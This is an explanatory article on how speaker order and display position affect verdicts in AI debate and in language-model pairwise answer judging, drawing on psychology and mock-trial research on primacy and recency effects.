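# Speaker order and position effects in debate and pairwise answer judging

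## The kinds of order and how their effects are measured

An order effect in judging is a change in a verdict caused by the arrangement of the two sides rather than their merits. Every comparison has some arrangement: one speaker opens a debate, one answer appears above the other on the page, and the question "Which is better, A or B?" names one option first. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when the earlier item gains influence from coming early, and a recency effect when the later item gains influence from coming late. A judge who systematically favours one position over many comparisons has a position bias. Here, "judge" means either a person or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers and companies now widely use language models to pick the better of two texts.

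### Debates and pairs of answers

In a debate, two sides defend different answers to a question before a judge who knows less about it than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debates between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Both systems see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.

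Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point, but learns of both because each debater has a reason to raise whatever damages the other's case. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. Some later experiments give the debaters more knowledge than the judge by withholding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for instance, the judges had only limited access to the source material, and the debaters quoted evidence from it.

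In pairwise judging, the judge sees one question and two finished answers and says which is better, or declares a tie if the rules allow one. The two sides do not respond to each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method for language models. In one of its examples, two chatbots answered a question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, then a request for three examples of how this affects daily life. One chatbot repeated, in slightly different words, that the money supply would increase. The other wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, preferred the second chatbot's answer. People also judge pairs on Chatbot Arena, a website where they put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the reply they like better. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month.

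Such verdicts matter because they are used to rank models, and the order of answers can change which model ranks first. *OSCAR* (2026), which proposes a way to correct rankings for display position, fitted judgments on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions that Zheng and colleagues built. A fit that ignored position put Claude-v1 first, while one that allowed for it put GPT-4 first, in line with human votes. Verdicts also serve as a training signal. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe training in which a language model ranks candidate answers and the ranking supplies the reward, and they name position bias as one weakness of the method. In the debate proposal, the judge's decision also trains the debaters, each of which learns to maximize its chance of winning.

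### Four kinds of order

Speaking order is the sequence in which debaters produce their speeches. It matters because debaters can respond only to speeches already given. The last word is the final speech, which the other side has no chance to answer. Who gets it depends on the number of speeches as well as on who opens. In the holiday debate, Alice opens and Bob has the last word if there are four statements, but if the debate stops after three, Alice has the last word.

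The verdict can also depend on when the debate stops. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a judge choosing between trips to Alaska and Bali may find Bali obviously right after Bob's first statement, then switch to Alaska after hearing about the passport problem because the judge doesn't know that expedited service exists. They suggested asking judges for their opinion at several points in a debate. If each new statement still reverses the judge's opinion at the end, the debate method is not working. A single reversal doesn't prove bias, though, because the latest statement may contain the decisive fact.

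Display order is the sequence in which the judge sees the finished texts, regardless of the order in which their authors wrote them. In pairwise judging, neither author has seen the other's text, so there is no speaking order. In a debate, display order normally follows speaking order, so an experimenter who wants to know which one matters has to vary them separately.

Suppose the experimenter takes the finished holiday debate and prints Bob's statements before Alice's. Bob still wrote his line about expedited passports after reading her objection, and Alice still opened without knowing he would choose Bali. Only the order in which the judge reads the statements has changed, so Bob's reply now appears before the objection it answers. If the verdict changes, the cause is either display order or inconsistency in the judge.

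A new debate in which Bob opens is a different test, because the words change. Alice now hears "Bali" before she has said anything and can raise the passport at once. Bob may use his answer to it earlier, or never get to use it. If the verdict changes, the cause may be the advantage of replying, the last word, the position on the page, or chance variation between two debates on the same question. Only a large number of debates can average out the chance variation.

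Irving and colleagues thought that speaking first might be a significant advantage or disadvantage, and some of their remedies change the debate itself. The two sides could debate the same question twice, each speaking first once, and the judge could then decide who did better overall, though this doubles the reading. Or both sides could write at the same time, each seeing only the statements from earlier rounds. Simultaneous turns remove the chance to reply within a round, but display order remains because the judge still has to read one of the two texts first.

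Option order is the sequence in which the question to the judge lists the possible verdicts, together with their labels. An experimenter can change it without moving either text by asking "Is B or A better?" instead of "Is A or B better?" Labels tend to follow position, so the first answer is labeled "Assistant A" whichever answer it is. Swapping the answers then changes both the position and the label of each, so the swap cannot distinguish a preference for the label A from a preference for the first position.

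Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether judges were favouring an answer's position or the name attached to it. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. The judges saw each pair in both orders, first with the usual names and then with new ones. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first position in 75.0% of cases with the usual names. With the new names, it favoured the first position in 11.2% and the second in 28.7%, so much of its apparent bias toward the first position was a bias toward the name "Assistant A". Renaming hardly affected GPT-4, which favoured the first position in 30.0% of cases before and 28.7% after.

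Those pairs were sometimes too close for people to tell apart, and the models are old. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges in March and April 2026 on more varied pairs. For the median judge among the 16 they ran repeatedly, changing the order changed the verdict on about 9% of MT-Bench pairs and about 17% of pairs in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

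### First-choice share and flip rate

The first-choice share is the fraction of verdicts that go to the first answer, over a set in which each side comes first equally often. A judge without position bias has a share of 50%. The balanced order is essential because if the better answer came first in most pairs, a perfect judge would also choose the first answer most of the time. In the raw form of RewardBench, a collection of nearly 3,000 answer pairs, the preferred answer always comes first, so Norman and colleagues randomized the order of each pair before using it. For speaking order, the equivalent figure is the fraction of debates won by the opening side, over a set in which each side opens equally often.

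The flip rate is the fraction of pairs on which the judge prefers a different answer once the order is reversed. Measuring it takes two verdicts on every pair, one in each order, but no knowledge of which answer is correct. A judge can look perfectly fair by its first-choice share and still have a high flip rate. Here is an invented judge who compares an answer X with an answer Y in ten pairs:

| Pair | Choice when X stands first | Choice when Y stands first | Verdicts for first place | Flip? |
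|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | 1 | no |
| 2 | X | X | 1 | no |
| 3 | Y | Y | 1 | no |
| 4 | X | X | 1 | no |
| 5 | Y | Y | 1 | no |
| 6 | Y | Y | 1 | no |
| 7 | X | Y | 2 | yes |
| 8 | X | Y | 2 | yes |
| 9 | Y | X | 0 | yes |
| 10 | Y | X | 0 | yes |

First place wins 10 of the 20 verdicts, a share of exactly 50%, yet the judge flips on 4 pairs out of 10. On pairs 7 and 8 first place wins in both orders, on pairs 9 and 10 second place does, and in the share these cancel out. The general rule is short. Let F be the fraction of pairs on which first place wins both times, and S the fraction on which second place wins both times. Then

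flip rate = F + S

first-choice share = 1/2 + (F − S)/2

The flip rate must therefore be high when the share is far from 50%, but it can take any value when the share is 50%. Norman and colleagues report position bias as the distance between the first answer's winning rate and one half. The largest value among their 21 judges on MT-Bench was 0.192, for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. If every verdict named a winner, the model chose the first answer either 69% or 31% of the time and flipped on at least 38% of the pairs. The figure has no sign, so it doesn't show which position the model favoured.

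Sorting the flips by direction shows how many favor each position, which a single number does not. *BayesJudge* (2026) does this for three judges on SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-sensitive verdicts on 908 samples. It chose the second answer shown both times in 794 and the first both times in one, while the remaining 113 fitted neither pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-sensitive samples, of which 68 favored the second position, 38 the first and 36 neither. Most of Haiku's reversals would show up in its first-choice share, but many of DeepSeek's would cancel out because they favor opposite positions.

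Ties make published flip rates hard to compare. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each verdict as 1, −1 or 0 and counts a pair as inconsistent unless reversing the order yields the exact opposite score. A win in one order and a tie in the other therefore counts as inconsistent, although the judge never preferred a different answer. Inconsistency rates on 1,120 pairs ranged from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. On the same verdicts, the flip rate as defined above would be the same or lower.

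### Telling position bias from random inconsistency

A judge may also change a verdict for reasons unrelated to order. People waver over close cases, and language models normally choose their words partly at random, to a degree the user controls with a setting called temperature. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes systematic position bias with this randomness. Any flip rate based on one run in each order mixes the two in the same way.

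The ten-pair table fits two explanations. The judge may firmly prefer the answer shown first on pairs 7 and 8 and the answer shown second on pairs 9 and 10, perhaps because the answers are long in one group and short in the other. Or the judge may have been guessing on eight of the ten pairs. Two guesses on the same pair disagree half the time, so eight guessed pairs produce four flips on average, split about evenly between the two positions.

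Repeating the judgment in each order distinguishes a firm preference for first place from guessing. If a judge sees pair 7 ten times with X first and ten times with Y first, a firm preference for first place leads it to pick X all ten times in the first order and Y all ten times in the second. A judge that is guessing picks X and Y about five times each in both orders.

Let p be the probability that the judge chooses X when X stands first, and q the probability that the judge chooses X when Y stands first. Two independent runs in opposite orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two independent runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) if X stands first and 2q(1 − q) if Y does. The opposite-order probability exceeds the average of the two same-order probabilities by (p − q)². This excess is zero when order makes no difference, even if the judge's choices vary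 between runs, and 1 when order alone determines the choice.

Norman and colleagues ran their judges three to five times on each pair, in both orders and at temperature zero, which suppresses most of the randomness. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability (agreement with itself across runs under identical conditions) of 0.992, the highest of the judges in that part of the study, and it also had the strongest position bias. Chance explains little of a preference this consistent. High repeatability also doesn't show that a judge is good, since a program that always picks the first option would be perfectly repeatable.

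Researchers need to check whether a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same pair again in the same order. Rerunning a whole test and comparing the averages doesn't show this. Feng and colleagues ran two judges ten times and got almost the same average inconsistency each time, but an average over thousands of pairs stays steady even when the verdicts on single pairs change.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used the most repetition, with 50 runs on each of 29 pairs. In this study, "flip rate" means the share of runs that go against the majority verdict on a pair. The rate was 13.3% at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature zero for GPT-4o-mini, and 13.9% and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The drop suggests that chance accounts for a large part of the flip rate at temperature 1. However, the order of the two answers also varied at random from run to run, so the figures combine chance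 with any order effect, and the flips that remain at temperature zero could come from either.

### A model of order and correctness on one scale

Percentages are an awkward unit for comparing the effect of position with the effect of a correct answer. A judge who is right 98% of the time can improve by at most two points, so an advantage that would raise another judge's accuracy by twenty points raises this one's by one or two. Statisticians use log-odds to avoid this problem. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 1 for 73%, 2 for 88% and 3 for 95%. The logistic function s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds back into a probability.

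The model has two parameters. Correctness strength, d, is the log-odds that being the correct answer adds to being chosen. Position strength, g, is the log-odds that first place adds, and it is negative for a judge who favours second place. The log-odds of choosing the answer that stands first are then

g + d, if the correct answer stands first

g − d, if the correct answer stands second

Accuracy is s(d + g) when the correct answer comes first. When it comes second, choosing the first answer is wrong, so accuracy is 1 − s(g − d), which equals s(d − g).

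If d = 1 and g = 1, the judge is right with probability s(2), or 88%, when the correct answer comes first. When it comes second, the probability falls to s(0), or 50%, because the bias toward first place exactly offsets the advantage of being correct. Without position bias, the same judge would be right 73% of the time in either order, slightly more than the 69% average across the two orders with the bias.

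If the pairs are easier, so that d = 3, and g stays at 1, accuracy becomes 98% in one order and 88% in the other. The gap between the orders shrinks from 38 points to 10 although the position bias is the same, so a gap in percentage points means little unless we know how hard the pairs were. To recover the parameters from the two accuracies, we convert both to log-odds; d is half their sum and g is half their difference.

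The model also shows that most of a judge's raw flip rate could be chance, even if the judge has a considerable position bias. With d = 1 and g = 1, single runs in opposite orders disagree half the time. Even in the same order, two runs disagree 21% of the time when the correct answer is first and 50% when it is second, or about 35% on average.

This approach comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a method for comparing items two at a time. Each item has a worth, π, and item i beats item j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). Davidson and Beaver added an order term in 1977 by multiplying the worth of the first item by a constant γ, which gives γπ_i/(γπ_i + π_j). Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, mention two uses for the term: taste tests, where a sample may benefit from being tasted first, and sport, where γ is home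 advantage. On the log scale, g is the log of γ and d is the log of the ratio between the two worths. Irving and colleagues point to a similar correction in Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points to make up for moving second.

Researchers who study language-model judges have returned to this model. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) give each judge its own order term and note that the result is the 1977 model in different notation. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a term for a judge's affinity with particular models. Omitting the order term can make a biased judge look insensitive to quality. In a worked example in *OSCAR*, a judge has a true sensitivity to quality of 1 and a position effect of 1, and the better answer comes first in 40% of the comparisons. A fit without a position term estimates the judge's sensitivity at 0.528.

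Estimating g requires data that can separate it from merit. If the correct answer always came first, we could estimate only the sum d + g from the verdicts, and a discerning judge would look the same as one who always picks first place. Showing each pair in both orders solves this. Cai and colleagues prove that this is not always necessary when several items are compared with one another. If A comes before B in one comparison, B before C in another and C before A in a third, the merits of A, B and C cancel when we add up the log-odds that first place wins in each, leaving three times the order term.

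The same formula works for display order, speaking order and option order, but the value of g will differ between them, so an estimate can't be interpreted without knowing which order the experimenter reversed. When a judge picks first place every time, no finite g fits the verdicts best. Butler and Whelan analyse the same kind of problem for teams that never lose. One judge in *OSCAR* comes close to this extreme, picking first place in more than 99% of its verdicts on pairs it judged in both orders.

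A more common problem is that a single g for all pairs measures only the net preference for one position. Fitted to the ten-pair table, the model gives g = 0 and treats the four flips as chance, even if every one of them would recur in repeated runs. An estimate of g therefore needs to be reported with a flip rate and some repeated runs in the same order.

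## Why the first or the last argument can sway people more

Experiments on people have found primacy effects, recency effects and sometimes neither. Psychologists have traced these effects to forgetting, to attention fading over a long message, to early information affecting how people interpret later information, and to people revising their beliefs one item at a time. Most experiments use texts or evidence written in advance, so they test the order of presentation rather than the advantage of replying to an opponent.

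### The law of primacy and its exceptions

In 1925 Frederick Hansen Lund gave college students a text defending one side of a controversial question, then one defending the other. The first text influenced their opinions more, whichever side it took. Lund called this the "law of primacy in persuasion". Under this law, as restated in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion* (Lawson, 1968), the side presented first changes opinion more than the side presented last, all else being equal.

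Researchers generally accepted the law of primacy until 1950, when Cromwell reported a recency effect. In 1957 Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale published *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*, a volume of experiments on the question. According to Smith's *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies found primacy, others recency, and still others neither. Hovland's group suspected that commitment was one cause of the disagreement, because people who take a stand after hearing only the first side may feel bound to it when they hear the second.

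By 1968 Lawson could write that primacy occurs "only under certain conditions". Timing was one of the first conditions that psychologists tested.

### Forgetting and the timing of the verdict

A judge can give little weight to an argument they have forgotten. *Ordering Proof* (Spottswood, 2015) reviews experiments in which people studied lists of words and then recalled as many as they could. With five words, order made little difference. With fifteen, people tested immediately recalled the last words more than 90% of the time, the first words about 65% of the time and the middle ones about 40%. A break of 10 or 30 seconds before the test eliminated the advantage of the last words but not that of the first.

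The usual explanation is that people have two kinds of memory. Working memory holds a few recent items until new ones replace them. Long-term memory keeps items much longer, and words near the start of a list are more likely to enter it. If a case is hard to remember, this predicts that a judge who decides immediately will lean towards the last argument, while one who decides after a break will lean towards the first. Lists of unrelated words are a poor model for arguments, though, because listeners can connect arguments into a story and so remember them better.

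Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested longer gaps in 1959. Forgetting is steep at first and then levels off, so a week-old message should be much weaker than a fresh one. When two messages come back to back, the first may also interfere with the second. To illustrate these two assumptions with invented numbers, suppose a fresh message has a strength of 100, which falls to 40 within a week and then barely changes. A message that comes straight after its rival falls to 30 instead, because of the interference.

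| Gap between the messages | Gap before the verdict | Strength of the first | Strength of the second | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 100 | 100 | neither |
| none | one week | 40 | 30 | primacy |
| one week | none | 40 | 100 | recency |
| one week | one week | 40 | 40 | neither |

Miller and Campbell tested order effects using the two sides of a damages suit over a defective vaporizer. The first side had the advantage (primacy) when people received both sides together and gave their verdict a week later. The second side had the advantage (recency) when a week separated the sides and the verdict followed immediately. Neither position had a clear advantage in the other two conditions.

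These results support the prediction about timing better than the explanation for it. Miller and Campbell also measured how much people remembered, and memory did not account for the change in their opinions. Smith also notes that memory alone does not strongly predict persuasion. Most debates and pairwise judgments belong in the first row of the table, where forgetting over days gives neither side an advantage. In a long debate, the last speech may still benefit from being in working memory.

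### Fading attention and early impressions

People may also pay less attention as a message goes on. A reader who studies the first page and skims the tenth will give the early arguments more weight, even if they remember everything they noticed. This primacy effect should shrink if something keeps the reader alert until the end.

In a 1983 study by Philip Tetlock, participants read evidence about a murder case and then judged whether the defendant was guilty. Early evidence influenced participants more than later evidence when they didn't have to justify their judgment, but not when they knew before reading that they would have to. Those who expected to justify their judgment may have read the later evidence more closely, or they may have held off on forming an opinion.

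Early information can also change how people interpret what follows. In 1946 Solomon Asch described someone to one group as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and gave another group the same list backwards. People who heard the good qualities first formed a better impression. Fading attention could explain part of this, but people may also have understood the same word differently depending on what came before it. For example, "critical" suggests a sharp mind when it follows "intelligent", but a habit of finding fault when it follows "envious".

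Spottswood collects similar results from other fields. In a consumer experiment, people were nearly twice as likely to choose the worse of two products if the first thing they learned about it was good. Physicians who read patient histories that fitted two diagnoses preferred the one that explained the earliest symptoms and gave less weight to later ones.

The legal scholar Dan Simon measured this kind of reinterpretation. People first rated the strength of separate pieces of evidence without knowing of any larger case. Later they saw nearly identical pieces within a complex case and had to reach a verdict. Their new ratings moved towards the verdict they chose, and they tended to misremember their earlier ratings as closer to the new ones. The shift also appeared when people did not know they would have to give a verdict, so it is more than a justification after the fact.

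If people form a leaning early and reinterpret later evidence to fit it, the first argument sways them more (primacy). However, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) point out in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* that the search for a coherent story could also favor the last argument (recency). For example, someone who settles on a story only at the end may build it around the evidence freshest in their mind.

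### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model in 1992 that allows for both directions. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a belief of strength S, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and each new item of evidence moves it:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

S_(k−1) is the belief before item number k arrives, which the model calls the anchor. The term s(x_k) is the person's evaluation of the item, R is the reference point for that evaluation, and w_k is the weight of the adjustment. When people ask whether an item speaks for or against a claim, R is 0 and s runs from −1 to 1. The weight depends on how far the belief can still move:

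w_k = β(1 − S_(k−1)), if the item supports the claim

w_k = αS_(k−1), if the item counts against the claim

The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive a person is to opposing and supporting evidence, respectively. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes the main consequence, which is that a given piece of contrary evidence weakens a strong belief more than a weak one.

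Suppose a company accuses an employee of stealing from its safe. One witness saw him at the scene, which the judge rates +0.6 as evidence of guilt. Another saw him shortly afterwards in a place he could hardly have reached in time, which the judge rates −0.6. The judge's initial belief in his guilt is 0.5, and α and β are both 1.

Incriminating witness first: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, then 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32

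Alibi first: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20, then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68

With the same two witnesses, the judge leans towards innocence if the alibi comes last and towards guilt if it comes first. The alibi lowers a belief in guilt of 0.80 by 0.48, but a belief of 0.50 by only 0.30, because the higher belief can fall further.

Let b be β times the evaluation of the supporting item, and let a be α times the evaluation of the opposing item without its minus sign. The supporting item multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − S, by 1 − b, and the opposing item multiplies the belief, S, by 1 − a. The final beliefs from the two orders therefore differ by a × b, whatever the starting belief. In the example, this gap is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. With two supporting items, the doubt is multiplied by both factors, so their order doesn't matter. The model therefore predicts recency for mixed evidence, with a larger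 effect for stronger items, and no order effect when all the evidence points the same way.

This differs from the standard rule for combining probabilities. On the log-odds scale, each independent item adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so the total is the same in either order. Two equally strong items on opposite sides would bring the judge back to 50%.

People may instead treat each item as an estimate of the answer and move their belief part of the way towards it. R is then the current belief, S_(k−1), and s runs from 0 to 1. This averaging form of the model predicts recency even when all the evidence points the same way, because a weak item at the end pulls down a belief that a strong item has raised.

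Both forms assume that people update after every item, which Hogarth and Einhorn call step-by-step processing. People who wait until the end make a single adjustment:

S_k = S_0 + w_k [s(x_1, …, x_k) − R]

Here s(x_1, …, x_k) is a single evaluation of all the evidence, and S_0 is the starting belief. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy in this case when the evidence is short and simple, because the first item tends to become the anchor. They expected recency when the evidence is complex, even if people give only a final verdict, because people who cannot hold everything in mind will update as they go. In a long series, they expected a pull towards primacy because people tire and respond less to each new item.

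### Tests of the model and the role of motivation

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, a 1993 test of the model, supported its prediction for mixed evidence. It found recency with inconsistent evidence, and the effect was stronger when the items differed more in subjective value. The effect persisted even after training intended to help people understand the task. The model also became a standard tool in accounting research, as *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) describes. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied it to auditors, who revise their view of a company's accounts as evidence arrives.

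Whether order matters can depend on a question asked between the two arguments. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. Participants in the main conditions read one text describing individual studies in favour of homeopathy and another explaining the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, they rated the trustworthiness of research on homeopathy after each text. Reading the consensus last made them more likely to say afterwards that homeopathy does not work, by 16 percentage points in one experiment and 15 in the other.

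In the third experiment, some participants did not give the halfway rating. Among those who did, putting the consensus last again raised the probability of disbelief, this time by 18 points. Among the others, it lowered the probability by 3 points, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had registered the first comparison in advance, while the second was exploratory.

The belief-adjustment model can explain the recency effect, since a halfway rating encourages people to update step by step. The researchers favoured the explanation that people want to be consistent: someone who has just called research on homeopathy trustworthy would be inconsistent if they then dismissed its overall findings. The results from participants who gave no halfway rating are harder to explain with the model. It predicts a primacy effect when people read two short texts and then make a single judgment,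 but these participants showed no clear order effect.

In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues use the term "evaluation bias" for a bias that comes from making a judgment rather than merely observing information. Irving and colleagues suggest that experimenters ask judges for their opinion at several points in a debate, but because of this bias, asking could change the order effect that the questions are supposed to reveal.

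How carefully people think about the messages also affects whether the first or the last sways them more. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, varied the order of two opposing messages and the personal relevance of the topic in two experiments. They found primacy when the situation made people think carefully about the messages and recency when it did not. A likely reason is that careful thought about the first message creates an opinion strong enough to resist the second.

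This seems to conflict with Tetlock's finding that accountability removed primacy. Spottswood notes that people often use careful reasoning to defend a conclusion they have already reached, which may explain part of the conflict. Effort may protect judges from primacy if they have not yet formed an opinion, but strengthen their opinion if they have.

### The order of evidence in mock trials

In American criminal trials the prosecution speaks first and last, so it could benefit from both primacy and recency. This makes it hard to separate the two effects using verdicts from real trials. Lawson expected primacy to influence jurors, and Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2022) quotes his view that one can predict this "with a reasonably high degree of confidence". He also found a study in which a warning about first impressions somewhat reduced the effect.

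Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli published an influential experiment on the order of the parties in 1972, and Thibaut and Walker discussed this work in a 1975 book. Participants heard a list of facts and repeatedly rated the defendant's conduct on a ten-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more lawful. In one condition, the prosecution went first and started with its strongest facts, while the defence went second and finished with its strongest. Spottswood reports an average rating of 6.77 in this condition and 3.5 when the order was reversed. The party that went last had a large advantage, but it also saved its strongest facts for the end, so the 3.27-point gap measures the effect of going last under very favourable conditions.

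Jurors in a real trial hear witnesses rather than a list of isolated facts, and courts tell them to keep an open mind until the end. Pennington (1982) came closer to these conditions, with opening statements, cross-examination and a judge's summing-up before the verdict, and found that evidence had more influence when it came early. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) compared people who rated guilt after each statement with people who gave only a final judgment. The first group was influenced more by later evidence. In the second group, evidence of innocence worked best when it came first. But if people in that group had already received information from outside the trial that suggested a motive, evidence of innocence worked best when it came last.

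The results of Pennington and of Kerstholt and Jackson fit the distinction between step-by-step and final judgments, but other experiments fit it less well. Carlson and Russo (2001) and Costabile and Klein (2005) found recency although participants judged only at the end. So did Enescu and Kuhn (2012), who varied only the middle of the trial. In a single experiment by Kassin and colleagues (1990), participants with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, showed primacy, while the others showed recency. This agrees with Haugtvedt and Wegener's results.

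Hogarth and Einhorn's model can explain recency in final judgments by saying that the evidence was so complex that people updated their opinions as they went along. But unless researchers decide in advance how much complexity is enough, the model can fit either primacy or recency. Costabile and Klein's data suggest memory as the explanation instead. Most of their recency effect disappeared when they controlled for how well participants remembered the evidence. Memory explained more in their experiment than in Miller and Campbell's.

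Neither the first nor the last argument was consistently more persuasive across these experiments. Spottswood still expects the first argument to sway jurors more in real trials, partly because jury instructions and other business usually come between the end of the arguments and the verdict. The memory experiments make that a reasonable inference, but of the seven mock-trial studies he tabulates, only Pennington's included such a pause.

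Experiments on opening statements offer some support for primacy. Pyszczynski and Wrightsman varied the length of the opening statements and kept the evidence the same. When the prosecution gave an extensive opening, mock jurors were more likely to convict, however long the defence's opening was. When the prosecution's opening was brief and the defence's was extensive, jurors tended to acquit. They tended to favour the first side to give a full account, which was not always the side that spoke first.

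Having the last word may even be a disadvantage. Englich and colleagues (2005) studied lawyers recommending sentences to a court one after the other, and suggested that defendants would do better if their side spoke first. One possible reason is that the prosecutor's figure becomes the anchor from which everyone else adjusts.

Later studies found recency more consistently. *The effect of evidence order on jurors’ verdicts* (2021) reports three experiments in which participants read about a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence, in varying orders. In two of them, fingerprints and a video confession were strong, while DNA and eyewitness testimony were weak. In the third, DNA was strong and fingerprints were weak, which helps rule out that people simply respond more to one type of evidence. Participants convicted more often when the last piece was strong than when it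 was weak. Another experiment with a different trial and six pieces of evidence also found recency and no primacy.

If participants took every item as some sign of guilt, the first form of the belief-adjustment model would predict no order effect in these trials, but the averaging form would predict the effect that appeared. For example, a juror might start with a belief in guilt of 0.5 and rate a strong item at 0.9 and a weak one at 0.6. With α and β both equal to 1, the juror ends at about 0.71 if the strong item comes last and at 0.63 if the weak item does. A prosecutor who finishes with a weak piece of evidence could therefore reduce the juror's belief in guilt, even though that evidence also points to guilt.

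Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020) tested whether an early leaning produces primacy in a legal case, and consistently found recency instead across two experiments with 221 and 332 participants. Participants considered twelve pieces of information about a theft from a company safe, the same case used in the worked example above. Temple Law School reports that 32% convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and the exculpatory evidence last, compared with 40% when the order was balanced, a difference of about 0.35 in log-odds.

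Some participants were also asked halfway through which verdict they leaned towards. Those who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned strongly towards guilt, but stating that view did not give the early evidence more influence on the final verdict. Participants did reinterpret the evidence to form a coherent story, as Simon's participants had, but the order of the evidence did not change how much they reinterpreted it, and the reinterpretation did not explain the order effect. People can therefore reinterpret evidence to fit their verdict without favouring what they saw first, at least in a case with only twelve pieces of information.

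## Speaking order and the last word when people judge debates

Speaking order changes what debaters say in a live debate, unlike in most of those experiments, which used prepared texts. It can therefore affect the verdict even when the judge gives early and late arguments equal weight.

### What a live exchange adds

The second speaker knows which arguments the opponent has chosen and can concentrate on those. The opening speaker has to guess which objections to expect, and answering them in advance may waste time on some the opponent never raises or reveal a weakness the opponent had missed.

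The last speaker has another advantage, because the opponent can't correct what they say. In the holiday debate, Bob ends by saying that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If it really took six weeks, Alice would need another turn to say so. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a mathematical analysis of the debate proposal, notes that debaters can make much bolder claims when they are certain the opponent won't get to respond.

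The paper also calculates the advantage of arguing last in a simplified debate. Each debater proposes a numerical answer to a question. They then take turns revealing facts to a judge, who forms an estimate, but they have too few turns to reveal them all. Each debater wants the judge's final estimate to be closer to their own answer than to their opponent's. This judge doesn't favour late arguments, so the advantage comes entirely from choosing the last fact after seeing the others.

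Suppose one debater answers 0.4 and the other 0.6. If both play as well as possible, the judge's final estimate is 0.7 when the debater with the higher answer argues last and 0.3 when the one with the lower answer does. An estimate of 0.7 is 0.1 from the higher answer and 0.3 from the lower one, so the debater with the higher answer wins by 0.2, and an estimate of 0.3 gives the other debater a win by the same margin. The paper proves that, whenever both answers lie between the two possible estimates, the debater who argues second wins by the distance between the answers.

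The gap between the two estimates, which the paper calls δ, also limits how accurate the judge can be. It is 0.4 in this example. If the true answer is 0.5, the judge is wrong by 0.2 in either order. If the true answer is anything else, the judge is wrong by more than 0.2 in at least one order. The paper uses this relationship as a practical test. If reversing the order changes the debaters' payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from leading the judge to the truth. A small change doesn't show that the judge is right, since a judge who ended at 0.9 in both orders could still be wrong.

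The opening speaker has advantages that this model leaves out. They can define the terms, choose which question seems central and give the judge the first account of the facts. In a debate about banning cars from a city centre, for example, a speaker who opens with children's safety forces the opponent either to argue about safety or to spend time changing the subject.

Judges can also discount the last speech because they know the opponent had no chance to reply. To do this well, they have to remember which claims are new and which the opponent could have answered earlier but ignored. Whether speaking first or last helps more therefore depends on the judge, the length of the debate and the rules about what the last speaker may say.

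### How trials and tournaments limit the last word

In American criminal trials the prosecution speaks first and last, and lawyers often justify this by its burden of proof. The jury must acquit unless the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the defence wins a close case. This compensates the defence for not having the last word, much as extra points in Go compensate the player who moves second. But the burden exists mainly to protect innocent people from conviction, so there is no reason to expect it to equal the advantage of speaking last.

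Trials also restrict what the last speaker can say. Lawyers must base their closing arguments on evidence that the jury has already heard and that the other side had a chance to challenge. The prosecution's final rebuttal is supposed to be limited to answering the defence. These rules make it harder to invent a fact at the end, although a lawyer can still offer a new interpretation of the evidence. German criminal courts limit the prosecution's advantage more directly by giving the defendant the last word.

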